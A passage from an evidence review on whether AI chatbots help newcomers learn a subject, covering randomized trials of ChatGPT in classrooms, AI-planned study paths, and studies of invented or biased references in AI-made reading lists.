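The result is harder to apply to a newcomer working alone because every student had an introductory text. Choosing that reading for them was part of a tutor's job, and the text gave them a reliable account against which to check ChatGPT's answers. Someone who starts with only a chatbot has neither advantage.

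The students also had little reason to finish early, because they had to stay in the lab for most of the hour. Contractor and Reyes point out that many students use AI to save time on ordinary coursework, so AI could help them learn more per minute and they could still learn less overall.

### Lower scores after 45 days in Brazil

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui describes a trial in which students were free to save time. In November 2024, 120 business undergraduates at a large Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence, such as its methods or its ethics. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, and the other half used textbooks, course notes and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, 85 of the students took a surprise test of 20 questions. Those who had used ChatGPT averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a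 difference of 0.68 SD.

| | Middlebury | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
| Study time | About 33 minutes in both groups | 3.2 hours with ChatGPT, 5.8 without (self-reported) |
| Task | Essay | Ten-minute talk |
| Content of the test | The subject the student had studied | All the topics, though each student prepared only one |
| Timing of the test | At once and after 7 days | After 45 days |
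| Effect of AI on scores | 0.27 SD higher both times | 0.68 SD lower |

The difference in study time seems the most likely explanation for the conflict. The Brazilian students with ChatGPT spent 45% less time preparing, so it would be surprising if they had remembered as much. Barcaui argues that study time explains only part of the gap, because adjusting for hours studied reduced it from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65.

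That adjustment is weak evidence. Students estimated their own hours, and errors in those estimates would leave part of the effect of time uncorrected. The published statistics are also inconsistent. Barcaui's averages and spreads for study time imply a t-statistic of about 11 for the difference between the groups, but the paper reports 4.92. The margin of error is about 0.46 points on the adjusted gap and roughly 0.7 points on the unadjusted one. The adjusted gap should have the larger margin, because the two groups' study times overlapped so little that few students with similar hours could be compared. Recalculated from the reported figures, its margin is about 1.1 points, which would make the adjusted gap indistinguishable from zero. The unadjusted gap is consistent with the reported averages and spreads.

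The longer delay could also matter, because knowledge gained with ChatGPT might last a week and then fade faster than knowledge gained by other means. Barcaui draws two forgetting curves that suggest this, but both start at an assumed 100% on the first day. No one tested the students when they finished preparing, so those with ChatGPT may have forgotten more or learned less to begin with.

The tests also differed in what they covered. Each Brazilian student prepared one topic but was tested equally on all of them, while the Middlebury test covered only the assigned subject. Brazilian students who searched through textbooks and articles for nearly six hours may have learned more about neighbouring topics than those who asked ChatGPT about their own. If so, part of the gap reflects how widely the students read rather than how well they remembered their topic.

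Barcaui's trial also lost 29% of its students before the test, though about equally from both groups. Nobody checked whether the comparison group avoided AI, but secret use would probably have narrowed the gap between the groups rather than caused it.

A larger study from China fits the explanation based on study time. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that, six months after pupils first used AI, their average time on a homework assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Their homework scores rose by 18%, but their scores on monthly exams without AI dropped by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. According to Contractor and Reyes, the losses were mainly among pupils who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that AI was doing the work. However, the study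 was not randomized and relies on pupils' own reports of when they started using AI.

### The wider evidence

Contractor and Reyes combined their results with those of 13 other randomized experiments that compared students who had AI with students who did not, then tested them all without it. The average effect was 0.18 SD in favour of AI, but the results vary too much for this average to be a good guide to any particular case. At the low end, high-school students in Turkey who had practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 0.19 SD below those who had practised without it. At the high end, undergraduates who reviewed construction engineering with AI and a structured way of prompting it scored 0.86 SD above those who had only lecture slides. Undergraduates who used AI without the guidance on prompting scored 0.09 SD above the lecture-slide group.

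The average comes from 26 estimates, but several experiments contributed more than one, and the Middlebury trial itself contributed four. Barcaui's trial is missing, although it seems to meet the published criteria. Including it would lower the average somewhat. The criteria exclude working professionals, such as the software engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who learned less with an AI assistant. Only one of the 13 other experiments contributed a delayed test. In that experiment, children learning to program with an AI code generator did 0.41 SD better after a week, although they had done no better immediately after the training.

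In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) published a broader review at Stanford. From 1,686 papers on AI in education, they identified 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect, 42 of them about tools for students. They concluded that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand a subject than those who use it to produce their work, but that neither use reliably improves learning. They did not calculate an average effect.

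Some of the trials they reviewed found gains similar to those at Middlebury, including one with engineering students learning about machine learning, but others found none. Among 124 people with a biology major who were studying meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, those using a chatbot with text and images did no better than those searching a textbook. Students also often enjoyed AI without learning more from it. In a trial in England with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, most preferred a GPT-3.5 chatbot to taking notes, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least.

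The distinction between using AI to understand material and using it to produce work is somewhat uncertain because it depends partly on how Walker and colleagues classified the trials. They count Barcaui's trial as producing work, but Barcaui let students ask ChatGPT for explanations as well as help with their talks, and did not record which they did. Walker and colleagues also accept that the Middlebury comparison between the two kinds of user does not establish cause and effect.

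They also found no evidence on whether gains from AI last for long. The lasting gains they report were measured by tests three days to a week after study.

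## Engineering students study machine learning with a map of the subject

A newcomer with a chatbot but no introductory text like the one at Middlebury has to work out what the subject consists of and where to begin. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) tested whether beginners learn more from ChatGPT if they also get a list of topics to study in order.

### Three days of self-study

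Anand and Idan recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, and asked them to learn as much as they could about large language models, including the machine-learning techniques behind them. Everyone first took a 15-question exam. Anand and Idan classed students with fewer than eight correct answers as novices and the rest as advanced. They then randomly assigned the students to use either only the free version of ChatGPT, or textbooks, videos, other people and any other resource except language models. Anand and Idan do not say which model ChatGPT was running.

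The students had to study for at least three hours a day for three days. They then took an exam of 28 multiple-choice questions and could bring one page of notes. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% of the available points and the other group 48%. The difference, about two questions or 0.33 SD, is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, 20 people left the comparison group before the final exam and only 9 left the ChatGPT group, and Anand and Idan analysed only those who finished. The trial understates the advantage of ChatGPT if the least motivated people left the comparison group, but overstates it if strong students left because they had better things to do. Anand and Idan do not report the size of the groups. If each group began with about 90 people, and those who left the ChatGPT group would have scored its average, the 20 who left the comparison group would have needed to average 0.84 to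 close the gap, which seems unlikely. If the comparison group was smaller, a lower average would have been enough.

The choice of subject may also have favoured ChatGPT. The exam was about language models, and someone who spends nine hours using one sees its strengths and mistakes at first hand. A student using ChatGPT to learn geology gets no such direct experience of the subject. The exam was also a weaker test of competence because people could use the page of notes to look up some of what they had studied, and nobody tested them again later.

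### A map, an extra hour and study partners

Novices who used ChatGPT without further guidance averaged only 0.38. Anand and Idan had randomly divided the novices who used ChatGPT into four groups and given three of them something extra.

| Novices using ChatGPT | Average score | SD |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Roadmap of topics in a recommended order | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Four hours of study a day instead of three | 0.37 | 0.22 |
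| Permission to study with others in their group | Not reported | Not reported |

The roadmap raised exam scores by about two questions. Most of the benefit seems to have gone to the weakest students. A score one standard deviation below the group's average was 0.31 with the roadmap and 0.16 without it, while a score one standard deviation above was about 0.6 in both groups.

The evidence for this benefit is thin. Anand and Idan report a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, which means that a gap this large would appear by chance 5% to 10% of the time if the roadmap made no difference. The evidence may be even weaker than that. With these averages and spreads, an ordinary two-sided t-test would need about 39 people in each of the two groups to reach p = 0.10. The groups may have been smaller, since four novice groups of 39 would leave only 23 of the 179 participants for everything else, and the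 comparison group alone lost 20. The reported p-value may come from a one-sided test or from an analysis that adjusts for earlier knowledge, but the paper doesn't specify.

The missing result for study partners is a further problem. If none of three interventions works, the chance that at least one will reach p = 0.10 is still about 27%, assuming independent tests. The extra hour clearly did not solve the novices' difficulties, and Anand and Idan conclude that these students lacked direction more than time. But with groups of this size, the study could have missed a small gain, and the paper does not report how long people actually studied.

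The comparison group did not receive the roadmap, so the trial cannot show whether it helps with ChatGPT in particular. The roadmap may have given ChatGPT users a sensible order of topics, which the other group already had from the textbook's chapters.

Anand and Idan also do not say who wrote the roadmap. The researchers gave it to the novices ready-made, so even a clear benefit would not show that ChatGPT could have written it.

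### Whether an AI could draw the map

*PersonaPath* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open language models on a related task: planning courses of study for 2,000 simulated learners, using 4,092 concepts from Chinese school and university textbooks. At each step, the model chose what the learner should study next, and a formula updated how well the learner knew the material. A plan was valid if every concept came after the ones it depends on and the model invented nothing. It was adaptive if it suited the learner's background and current level.

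| Plans by DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model overall | School subjects | University subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 90.9% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | 44.3% | 42.5% |
| Valid, adaptive and efficient in reaching the goal | 29.5% | 14.6% |

So the model could usually put school subjects in a workable order but had more trouble with university subjects, which are closer to what a newcomer to a science needs. It also adapted fewer than half of its plans adequately to the learner.

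A person who asks a chatbot for a study plan usually gets the whole plan at once. When Liu and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, plan this way instead of step by step, the share of valid plans rose from 71% to 84%, but the share of adaptive plans fell from 45% to 16%. An orderly, general plan may be enough for a beginner, since the Texas novices apparently all had the same roadmap. When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant textbooks to the list, only 16% of the model's step-by-step plans were valid.

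These models are much weaker than the best models of December 2026, and no real person studied from the plans. Liu and colleagues also supplied the textbooks, whose order followed standard teaching practice. The test therefore measures how well a model plans a path through material that is already organized, which is easier than organizing an unfamiliar field.

*Personalized Learning Path Planning with Goal-Driven Learner State Modeling* (2025) describes a trial in which real learners used Pxplore, a system that plans the next lesson from a learner's goals and progress. Learners who followed its plan improved from 62% to 90% on tests, more than those whose next lesson came from a simpler system that retrieves related material. A computer chose the lessons for both groups, so the trial doesn't show how Pxplore compares with a teacher's syllabus.

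### Choosing the next practice problem

A much larger trial tested guidance on a finer scale. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a Python course in ten Taipei high schools from January to June 2025. All the students had the same lectures, took the ten modules in the same order, and used the same AI tutor, which ran on GPT-4o and was instructed not to give direct answers. Half of the students, chosen at random, worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard in each module. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

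To choose well, the algorithm has to estimate what a student understands. Older programs do this from right and wrong answers, but here students had to keep trying until their code worked, so everyone got every problem right. Most first attempts failed, often because of a typing error. Chung and colleagues therefore had a language model count only the attempts that changed the logic of the code, since a student who needs fewer of these has probably understood more. The algorithm also used the quality of the student's conversations with the tutor.

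It begins with many possible descriptions of the student, each of which combines a starting level, a learning speed and a ceiling. After every problem, it gives more weight to the descriptions that fit the number of attempts the student needed. In a simplified example, it might start with two equally likely descriptions: a fast learner who needs 2 serious attempts on average, and a slow learner who needs 5. Chung and colleagues use the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, in which the probability of k attempts when the average is λ is

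P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

If the student needs 4 attempts, this formula gives 9.0% for the fast learner and 17.5% for the slow one. The probability that the student is a slow learner therefore rises from 50% to 17.5 / (9.0 + 17.5), or 66%.

The algorithm then simulates many possible series of easy, medium, hard and very hard problems. It finds the series that should leave the student performing best, assigns only the first problem in it, and repeats the calculation after the student solves it. The simulations assume that students learn more from harder problems.

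At the end of the course, the students took a written exam without devices. Those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28). The exam came months after the early modules, so it tests lasting competence better than the one in Texas. Chung and colleagues analysed 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. They excluded those who dropped out or were suspected of cheating, among others, but found no significant difference in losses between the groups.

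The paper compares the gain to as much as six to nine months of schooling, which probably overstates it. The comparison uses a general benchmark of 0.20 to 0.30 SD of learning per year, but this exam covered only the Python course, and teaching usually has larger effects on narrow tests than on broad ones.

Students in both groups solved about the same number of problems, but those with the adaptive order spent more time on them and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, this extra effort accounted for almost all of the gain. Chung and colleagues caution that students chose how hard to work, so something else may explain part of the link between effort and gain. In Texas, an extra hour a day made no difference, perhaps because the novices had nobody to tell them how to use it.

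Chung and colleagues also randomly varied the tutor's teaching instructions and found no meaningful differences in exam results. But all the versions withheld direct answers, so the comparison provides little evidence about tutors that give them.

### Skill in using the AI

Anand and Idan's main claim is that who learns most from ChatGPT depends on "AI Interaction Competence", their term for skill in asking an AI precise questions, checking its answers and refining them over several turns. In their trial, people with more of this skill gained more from access to ChatGPT (p < 0.05). Neither grades (p = 0.59) nor prior knowledge (p = 0.2) predicted the gain. Novices gained more than advanced students, but only if their skill was high. The roadmap seemed to help most where the skill was low, though this result was also only weakly significant.

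If this is right, a newcomer should learn to question an AI before worrying about background reading. But the paper is inconsistent about how Anand and Idan measured the skill. According to the methods section, students rated their own skill in a survey before the trial. According to the results section, they did not, and Anand and Idan inferred it from behaviour, but the paper describes no test or scoring of that behaviour.

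A self-rating could reflect confidence, enthusiasm or hours spent with ChatGPT. If the researchers instead judged the skill from how people used ChatGPT during the trial, good learners may have looked skilled because they were learning well. The measure also correlated with scores on the first exam (0.46), so it was not independent of prior knowledge. The analysis leaves out everyone who dropped out, so it could miss people who were bad at using ChatGPT and gave up.

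Results for grades and prior knowledge are also weaker than Anand and Idan suggest. A p-value of 0.2 doesn't show that prior knowledge makes no difference, especially in a trial this small. To show that interaction skill matters more, they would need to compare the effects directly, and they report no such comparison.

Teaching the skill is a more direct test, and the results so far are mixed. *Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction* (2026) reports a semester-long trial in which 979 students in an introductory programming course learned to use AI as a tutor through one of four kinds of lesson. Students' prompting improved more when the lesson involved them more actively, but there were no direct differences between the groups in exam results. Every group had some instruction, so the trial doesn't show how students would have done without any.

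Prescribing the questions may work better. In the construction-engineering trial mentioned earlier, students did much better with AI when they had a five-step sequence for prompting it, which Hou, Xiao and colleagues designed for *The Role Of Instructional Guidance In Generative AI-Assisted Learning*. The students didn't need to know in advance what to ask. This kind of guidance does not always help, but Contractor and Reyes count four successes among six experiments that steered how people learned with the same AI.

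The Taipei trial suggests that how well students use an AI depends partly on the task. Chung and colleagues had a language model rate each student's conversations with the tutor from 1 to 10, with higher marks for seeking explanations than for seeking answers. Students randomly assigned to the adaptive order scored higher, although nobody had taught them to prompt. Students have more reason to ask for the answer when a problem is far too hard.

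### Whether beginners gain less

An older study, *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024), found that AI helped people who already knew something and did little for those who knew least. The researchers ran two laboratory experiments at a German university in June 2024 and analysed data from 176 students. The students had 45 minutes to learn basic Python from explanations and exercises, and some could also use GPT-3.5, which is now very outdated. Everyone took 20-question tests before and after, without AI.

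Access to the model made no significant difference overall. Lehmann and colleagues then compared the students who had scored above the median on the first test with the rest. Access raised the final score by about 2.6 questions for the higher scorers but changed it by only 0.04 of a question for the others.

Lehmann and colleagues' conclusion that AI harms students with little prior knowledge is too strong. The lower scorers with AI ended up about level with similar students who had no AI. The harm appears only when comparing students who completed the same number of exercises, where those with AI answered about one question fewer. But the AI affected how many exercises students completed. A student who finished 16 exercises alone may well be more able than one who finished 16 with help, so the comparison is not between similar students.

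The higher scorers were not experts either. Almost four in five students had never programmed in Python, and the average score on the first test was about 3 out of 20. The division may therefore have sorted students by how quickly they learned as much as by how much they already knew.

The setting can easily change how beginners use AI. In Lehmann and colleagues' first experiment, the laboratory computers accidentally blocked copying and pasting. When the researchers allowed it in the second, students with AI sent an average of 7.7 messages instead of 4.5, and the share of messages asking for solutions rose from 42% to 64%. These students completed more exercises but understood each topic less well, and their final scores hardly changed.

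Newer trials do not clearly confirm that beginners gain less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which tested people on laboratory tasks, found no sign that earlier experience in biology changed the effect of AI (p = 0.27). Anand and Idan also found no significant difference by prior knowledge, but there may be one in their data. Among people using other resources, those who knew least at the start improved most. ChatGPT gave the least knowledgeable no obvious further advantage, while those with moderate or high knowledge seemed to do better with it. Anand and Idan suggest that people need some knowledge of a subject to know what to ask and to notice when an answer is incomplete.

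In Taipei, the adaptive order raised beginners' exam scores by 0.215 SD, compared with 0.008 SD for students who already had some skill in Python. Chung and colleagues report that a direct comparison of the two groups gave consistent results, but the published p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.27 SD on the 0.207 SD difference, so it could be due to chance.

Every student in Taipei had the AI tutor, and the trial compared two ways of ordering the practice, so its result does not contradict the German one. Beginners may gain little from a chatbot that only answers their questions, yet still benefit when they don't have to choose what to work on next. That would also fit the older research on expertise, in which people with little prior knowledge learned more with extra support.

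## Reading lists and literature guides made by AI

The Texas novices received a list of topics, but a newcomer working alone may also ask an AI to choose the reading. In *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a 2026 survey of 435 students in Saudi Arabia, 67% reported that language models had introduced them to new study resources and references. The trustworthiness of such recommendations depends partly on how the AI produces them.

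### How an AI picks a paper

When a language model writes a reference without looking it up, it predicts which words are likely to come next, as it does with any other text. It will probably get the authors, title and year right if thousands of documents in its training data cite the paper, but if only a handful do, it may make up a title that fits the subject. Naser (2026) notes in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* that invented references often attach real researchers' names to papers that don't exist.

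A search system starts from papers that exist. An older method called BM25 scores each paper by how often the query's words appear in it, giving rare words more weight. Semantic search converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the passages closest to the query. Semantic search should suit newcomers because someone who asks how cells digest their own parts may find papers on autophagy without knowing the word.

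An agent goes further by searching several times and writing a survey of what it finds. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) is an open system of this kind that searches 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word passages. It collects the 100 passages closest in meaning to the question. It also turns the question into keywords, retrieves the ten most-cited papers for each keyword from the search engine Semantic Scholar, and adds ten results from a web search of academic sites. A second model then reads each passage alongside the question and scores its relevance. The final ranking favors highly cited papers and includes at most three passages per paper.

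Giving papers credit for citations can change what a newcomer reads. Suppose a little-known paper has a relevance score of 0.80 and a citation score of 0.1, while a famous one has 0.76 and 0.9. If the system adds a tenth of the citation score to the relevance score, the little-known paper gets 0.81 and the famous one gets 0.85, so the less relevant paper ranks higher.

OpenScholar's language model next writes a draft in which each citation points to a retrieved passage, and up to three comments on the draft's weaknesses. If a comment identifies something missing, such as results from another type of task, the system runs a new search. The model revises the draft after each comment, then checks that every claim that needs a source has one. If a source is missing, the model looks for one among the retrieved passages. This last step carries some risk because the model is looking for support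 for a sentence it has already written.

OpenScholar searches for what its draft lacks, whereas a human reader often follows the references from one paper to the next. *Paper Circle* (Kumar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. Some interpret the request, search, and sort the results. Another looks up related literature to place a paper among earlier work and check its citations.

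A more complex search system does not always find better papers. On 50 test queries, the best version of Paper Circle found the intended paper 80% of the time, compared with 78% for BM25, a method that matches words. That is a difference of one query. BM25 also beat most of the other agents. But some queries took their topic from the intended paper's own title, keywords or abstract, which favours word matching, and a newcomer would rarely phrase a query so well.

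The evidence for OpenScholar is more encouraging. Sixteen scientists compared its answers with answers by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, which had taken about an hour each to write. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time when it ran on a small model and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o, compared with 32% for GPT-4o alone. The judges were specialists choosing the more useful text, so their preferences don't show what a beginner would learn from it. According to Nature Asia (2026), OpenScholar's developers caution that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

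### References that do not exist

Naser asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and looked up all 69,557 answers in three databases. The models had no search tools. GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its references and Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8%. At those rates, a ten-paper reading list would include about one nonexistent paper if it came from GPT-5-mini and nearly six if it came from Haiku 4.5.

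The true rates are probably somewhat lower. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the supposedly invented references, it found that 8 were real. The rates also appear to count near matches as inventions, and the same check found that 71 of 75 near matches were genuine. Both models are small and date from 2025, and the best models of December 2026 may do better. However, newer models are not always more reliable, since the older Haiku 3.5 invented a smaller share of its references (48.8%) than Haiku 4.5.

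Every model invented more references when Naser asked for recent papers than when he asked for foundational ones. The published rates are 74.1% and 55.0%, but they cannot both be right for the whole sample, because both exceed the overall rate of about 42%. The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Models also invent more references on less familiar subjects. In an earlier study that Naser cites, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less well-known conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. A newcomer who asks a model without search for the latest work in a narrow specialty is therefore especially likely to get invented references.

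AI tools invent far fewer citations when they can search the literature. Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone invented 78% to 90% of its citations when asked for recent literature. OpenScholar invented none in computer science or biomedicine, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. A 2026 test of search tools in cardiology, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, found no invented references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%). Nine of them concerned an emerging topic, and all came after the eleventh reference in a list. Asking for a short list may therefore be safer than asking for a complete one.

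Systems with search can still produce false links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten systems from 2024 and 2025 gave in answer to research questions. It counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of these links may once have worked.

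| System | Links tested | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But the study included only two such agents, and Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the links from the pair. OpenAI's agent did better than most of the ordinary systems, so the difference reflects Google's agent more than agents in general.

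Invented links are also fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged.

Newcomers who avoid chatbots can still encounter invented references, because some have reached the scientific literature. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that, of 300 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, 60 contained at least one AI hallucination. Peer reviewers missed invented references in some of these papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 false references in papers from another such conference, NeurIPS 2025. Two thirds were entirely made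 up, and the rest mixed real and false details.

A newcomer can usually catch an invented reference by searching for its title. They can also ask several models and compare the answers. Naser found that when at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. But works that several models cite are likely to be famous, so this method may make the list narrower as well as more reliable.

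### Famous papers and missing criticism

A reading list can misrepresent a field even if every paper on it exists. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers presented at language-technology conferences in 2025 and removed sentences containing citations. Six models then wrote replacements, using the sentences on either side and citing the same number of papers as the original. The researchers could then compare the papers each model cited with those a human author had cited in the same place.

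The models favoured papers that were already well known. In passages where every model cited at least one identifiable paper, GPT-5.1's supporting references had about 3.7 times as many citations as the human authors' references, and DeepSeek-V3.2's had 4.7 times as many. Naser's results suggest that models that invent fewer references also cite better-known papers. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano invented the fewest references and cited the most famous papers, with medians of more than 1,000 citations each, compared with 362 for Haiku 4.5.

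Evidence conflicts on whether AI models favour older or newer papers. For sentences that disagreed with earlier work, the models that Liu, Chen and colleagues tested cited papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human authors did, partly because the models' training ended before the newest papers appeared. But *Who Gets Cited?* (Jiangen He, 2025) summarises an earlier study in which models preferred more recent work, shorter titles and prestigious journals.

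The preference for famous papers can be useful, since a beginner often needs those first, but it misleads a newcomer who takes them for the current state of the field. AgenticScholar's demonstration *How to Explore a New Research Field Using ScholarAssist* starts with a question to an agent about recent trends in a branch of database research, followed by a request for the most influential papers. That order may help if the agent can search, since models working from memory invent more references when asked for recent work.

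The models were worse at reproducing criticism. Among citing sentences written by humans, 19% disputed earlier work or contrasted it with the authors' own, compared with 11% to 17% of those written by the models. When the human sentence was critical, GPT-5.1's replacement was critical 45% of the time and supportive 29% of the time. In one example, a paper had cited evidence that language models fail to apply an understanding of other people's minds when making decisions. GPT-5.1 instead cited, as support, a paper suggesting that models may have developed such an understanding.

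The models were guessing what a missing sentence had said, which could explain some of the difference from human authors. A cautious guesser would tend to write neutral sentences, because 60% of the originals were neutral. But caution does not explain why GPT-5.1 wrote supportive sentences 41% of the time, compared with 21% for human authors. Giving GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract hardly changed the result, and neither did live web search. In a sample where a third of the human sentences were critical, about 10% of GPT-5.1's were critical, with or without search.

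These figures only partly measure whether minority positions are left out, because a critical sentence may express the majority view and a neutral one may express a minority view. The papers also come from a single field. Still, a newcomer who learns a subject from sentences like these will see fewer disputes than the literature contains.

Human reading lists are also biased, towards the compilers' own work and that of their collaborators. Among the references the researchers could trace through co-author networks, 7% to 10% of the human authors' references were to their own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% of the models'. An AI may therefore suggest authors whom a supervisor would overlook. However, the tracing covered only about a quarter of the human references, and it is weakest for people who have published little.

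### Claims that go beyond the source

A real reference may not support the sentence that cites it. According to a headline on the news site PsyPost, beside Hedrih's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026), more than 10% of claims in Google's AI search summaries are not supported by their cited sources. The figure is only a rough guide because the headline gives no model version or method, and Google's summaries for the general public may differ from a survey of scientific literature.

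In *Peer-reviewed by human experts* (2025), specialists examined an AI-written review of how training one side of the body affects the other. Some of its 62 citations did not match the claims they were attached to, and several sentences had no reference. Two citations led only to pages listing a topic, so the specialists couldn't tell which articles the AI was citing. The AI also relied heavily on other reviews, and 84% of its citations were to free versions of papers. Two of those were early drafts that differed meaningfully from the published articles. A newcomer who opens such a draft may find the claim there and never learn that it changed before publication.

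Summaries can also omit the conditions attached to a result. For example, a summary might describe a drug's effect without saying that it was tested only in mice, or present a correlation from one hospital as a general rule. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared models' answers with those experts had written for formal reviews of medical evidence. Average agreement was 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that both answers make the same points. The models gave more general background, while the experts' answers were more relevant and nuanced. This comparison shows a loss of detail but does not measure how often the models overstated a finding.

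The consequences for a newcomer depend on which errors leave something to check.

| Failure | Effect on a newcomer's picture of the field | What an outsider can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Evidence seems to exist where there is none | Almost always detectable by looking up the title |
| Real paper that does not support the claim | A false statement borrows the authority of a good source | Often detectable by finding the passage, unless reading it takes expertise |
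| Preference for much-cited work | An old consensus looks current | Dates and citation counts are visible, but the omitted papers are not |
| Missing criticism | A disputed result looks settled | Rarely noticeable without searching for objections |
| Summary broader than the paper | A result from one setting looks like a general law | Often detectable by comparing the summary with the sample and stated limits |

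The machine-learning researcher with the gravitational-wave paper could check an explanation against the paper itself, but a reader can't tell from a reading list alone what it has left out. Asking the AI for the strongest published objections to each main paper may recover some of the missing work, and readers can also check the list against a recent review by human specialists.

### Whether AI help displaces reading

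These checks require the newcomer to open the papers. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested the effect of giving students a tutor as well as a text. In February 2025, 334 university students in Berlin had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an introductory economics textbook. Some had only the text. Others also had a tutor based on GPT-4 that drew its answers from the course material, available either throughout or only after ten minutes of reading. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

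Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average. Students who had it throughout scored 0.34 SD above those with only the text. Those who had to read before using it scored 0.13 SD above the text-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fischer and colleagues had predicted that making students read first would work better. Their abstract calls the 0.21 SD advantage of unrestricted over delayed access significant, but the p-value is 0.066, so the trial only suggests that delaying access lowers scores compared with unrestricted access.

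The students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the chat opened, while the others asked more as the session went on. Fischer and colleagues think the delay let confusion build up, whereas students with constant access could clear up each difficulty as it arose. Those with constant access seemed to ask for more summaries and memory aids and fewer explanations of concepts, though that difference was only weakly significant. If the difference is real, their advantage did not come from asking deeper questions.

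The paper's title claims more than its data support. Fischer and colleagues timed reading only until a student's first question, which came after 5.7 minutes with unrestricted access and 11.2 minutes with delayed access. After that, the text and the chat were both on screen, and nobody recorded which one the student was looking at. Students with unrestricted access asked roughly six questions in all, so they had time to read between questions, but the trial cannot show whether they did.

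The tutor also helped some students more than others. Access raised scores by 0.50 SD among students who cared less about avoiding boredom during the session, but by only about 0.02 SD among those who cared more. This was one of five such comparisons, which Fischer and colleagues call merely suggestive. Both groups with a tutor became about 0.2 SD more confident in their results, even though the group that had to wait showed no clear gain.

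Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun reached a less favourable conclusion about AI summaries. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports that they ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. In the first, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either ChatGPT or a Google search, and then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. According to Hedrih, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, and put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more similar from person to person.

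In another experiment, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same results, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary. The difference persisted, so it could not have come from ChatGPT finding worse information. It also persisted when summaries came with live web links. This matters for reading lists because a survey with references at the end can also tempt readers to stop there. In a further experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned, and they found the advice based on AI less helpful and less trustworthy, as infoDOCKET's *AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports.

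Melumad and Yun measured depth mostly by what people reported about their own learning and what they wrote afterwards. A participant could understand gardening well and still write two dull paragraphs about it, especially since the pay did not depend on the quality of the advice. Fischer and colleagues tested knowledge directly and paid for correct answers, so their trial is better evidence about learning, but it covered only one short text and tested people immediately afterwards.

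The two sets of results are compatible. In Berlin, everyone received a good text, the tutor supplemented it, and no one could finish early. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, the summary replaced the sources, and people used it to save time. The trials at Middlebury and in Brazil differed in much the same way. AI seems more likely to help newcomers who use it while reading the chosen papers than those who read its summary instead.

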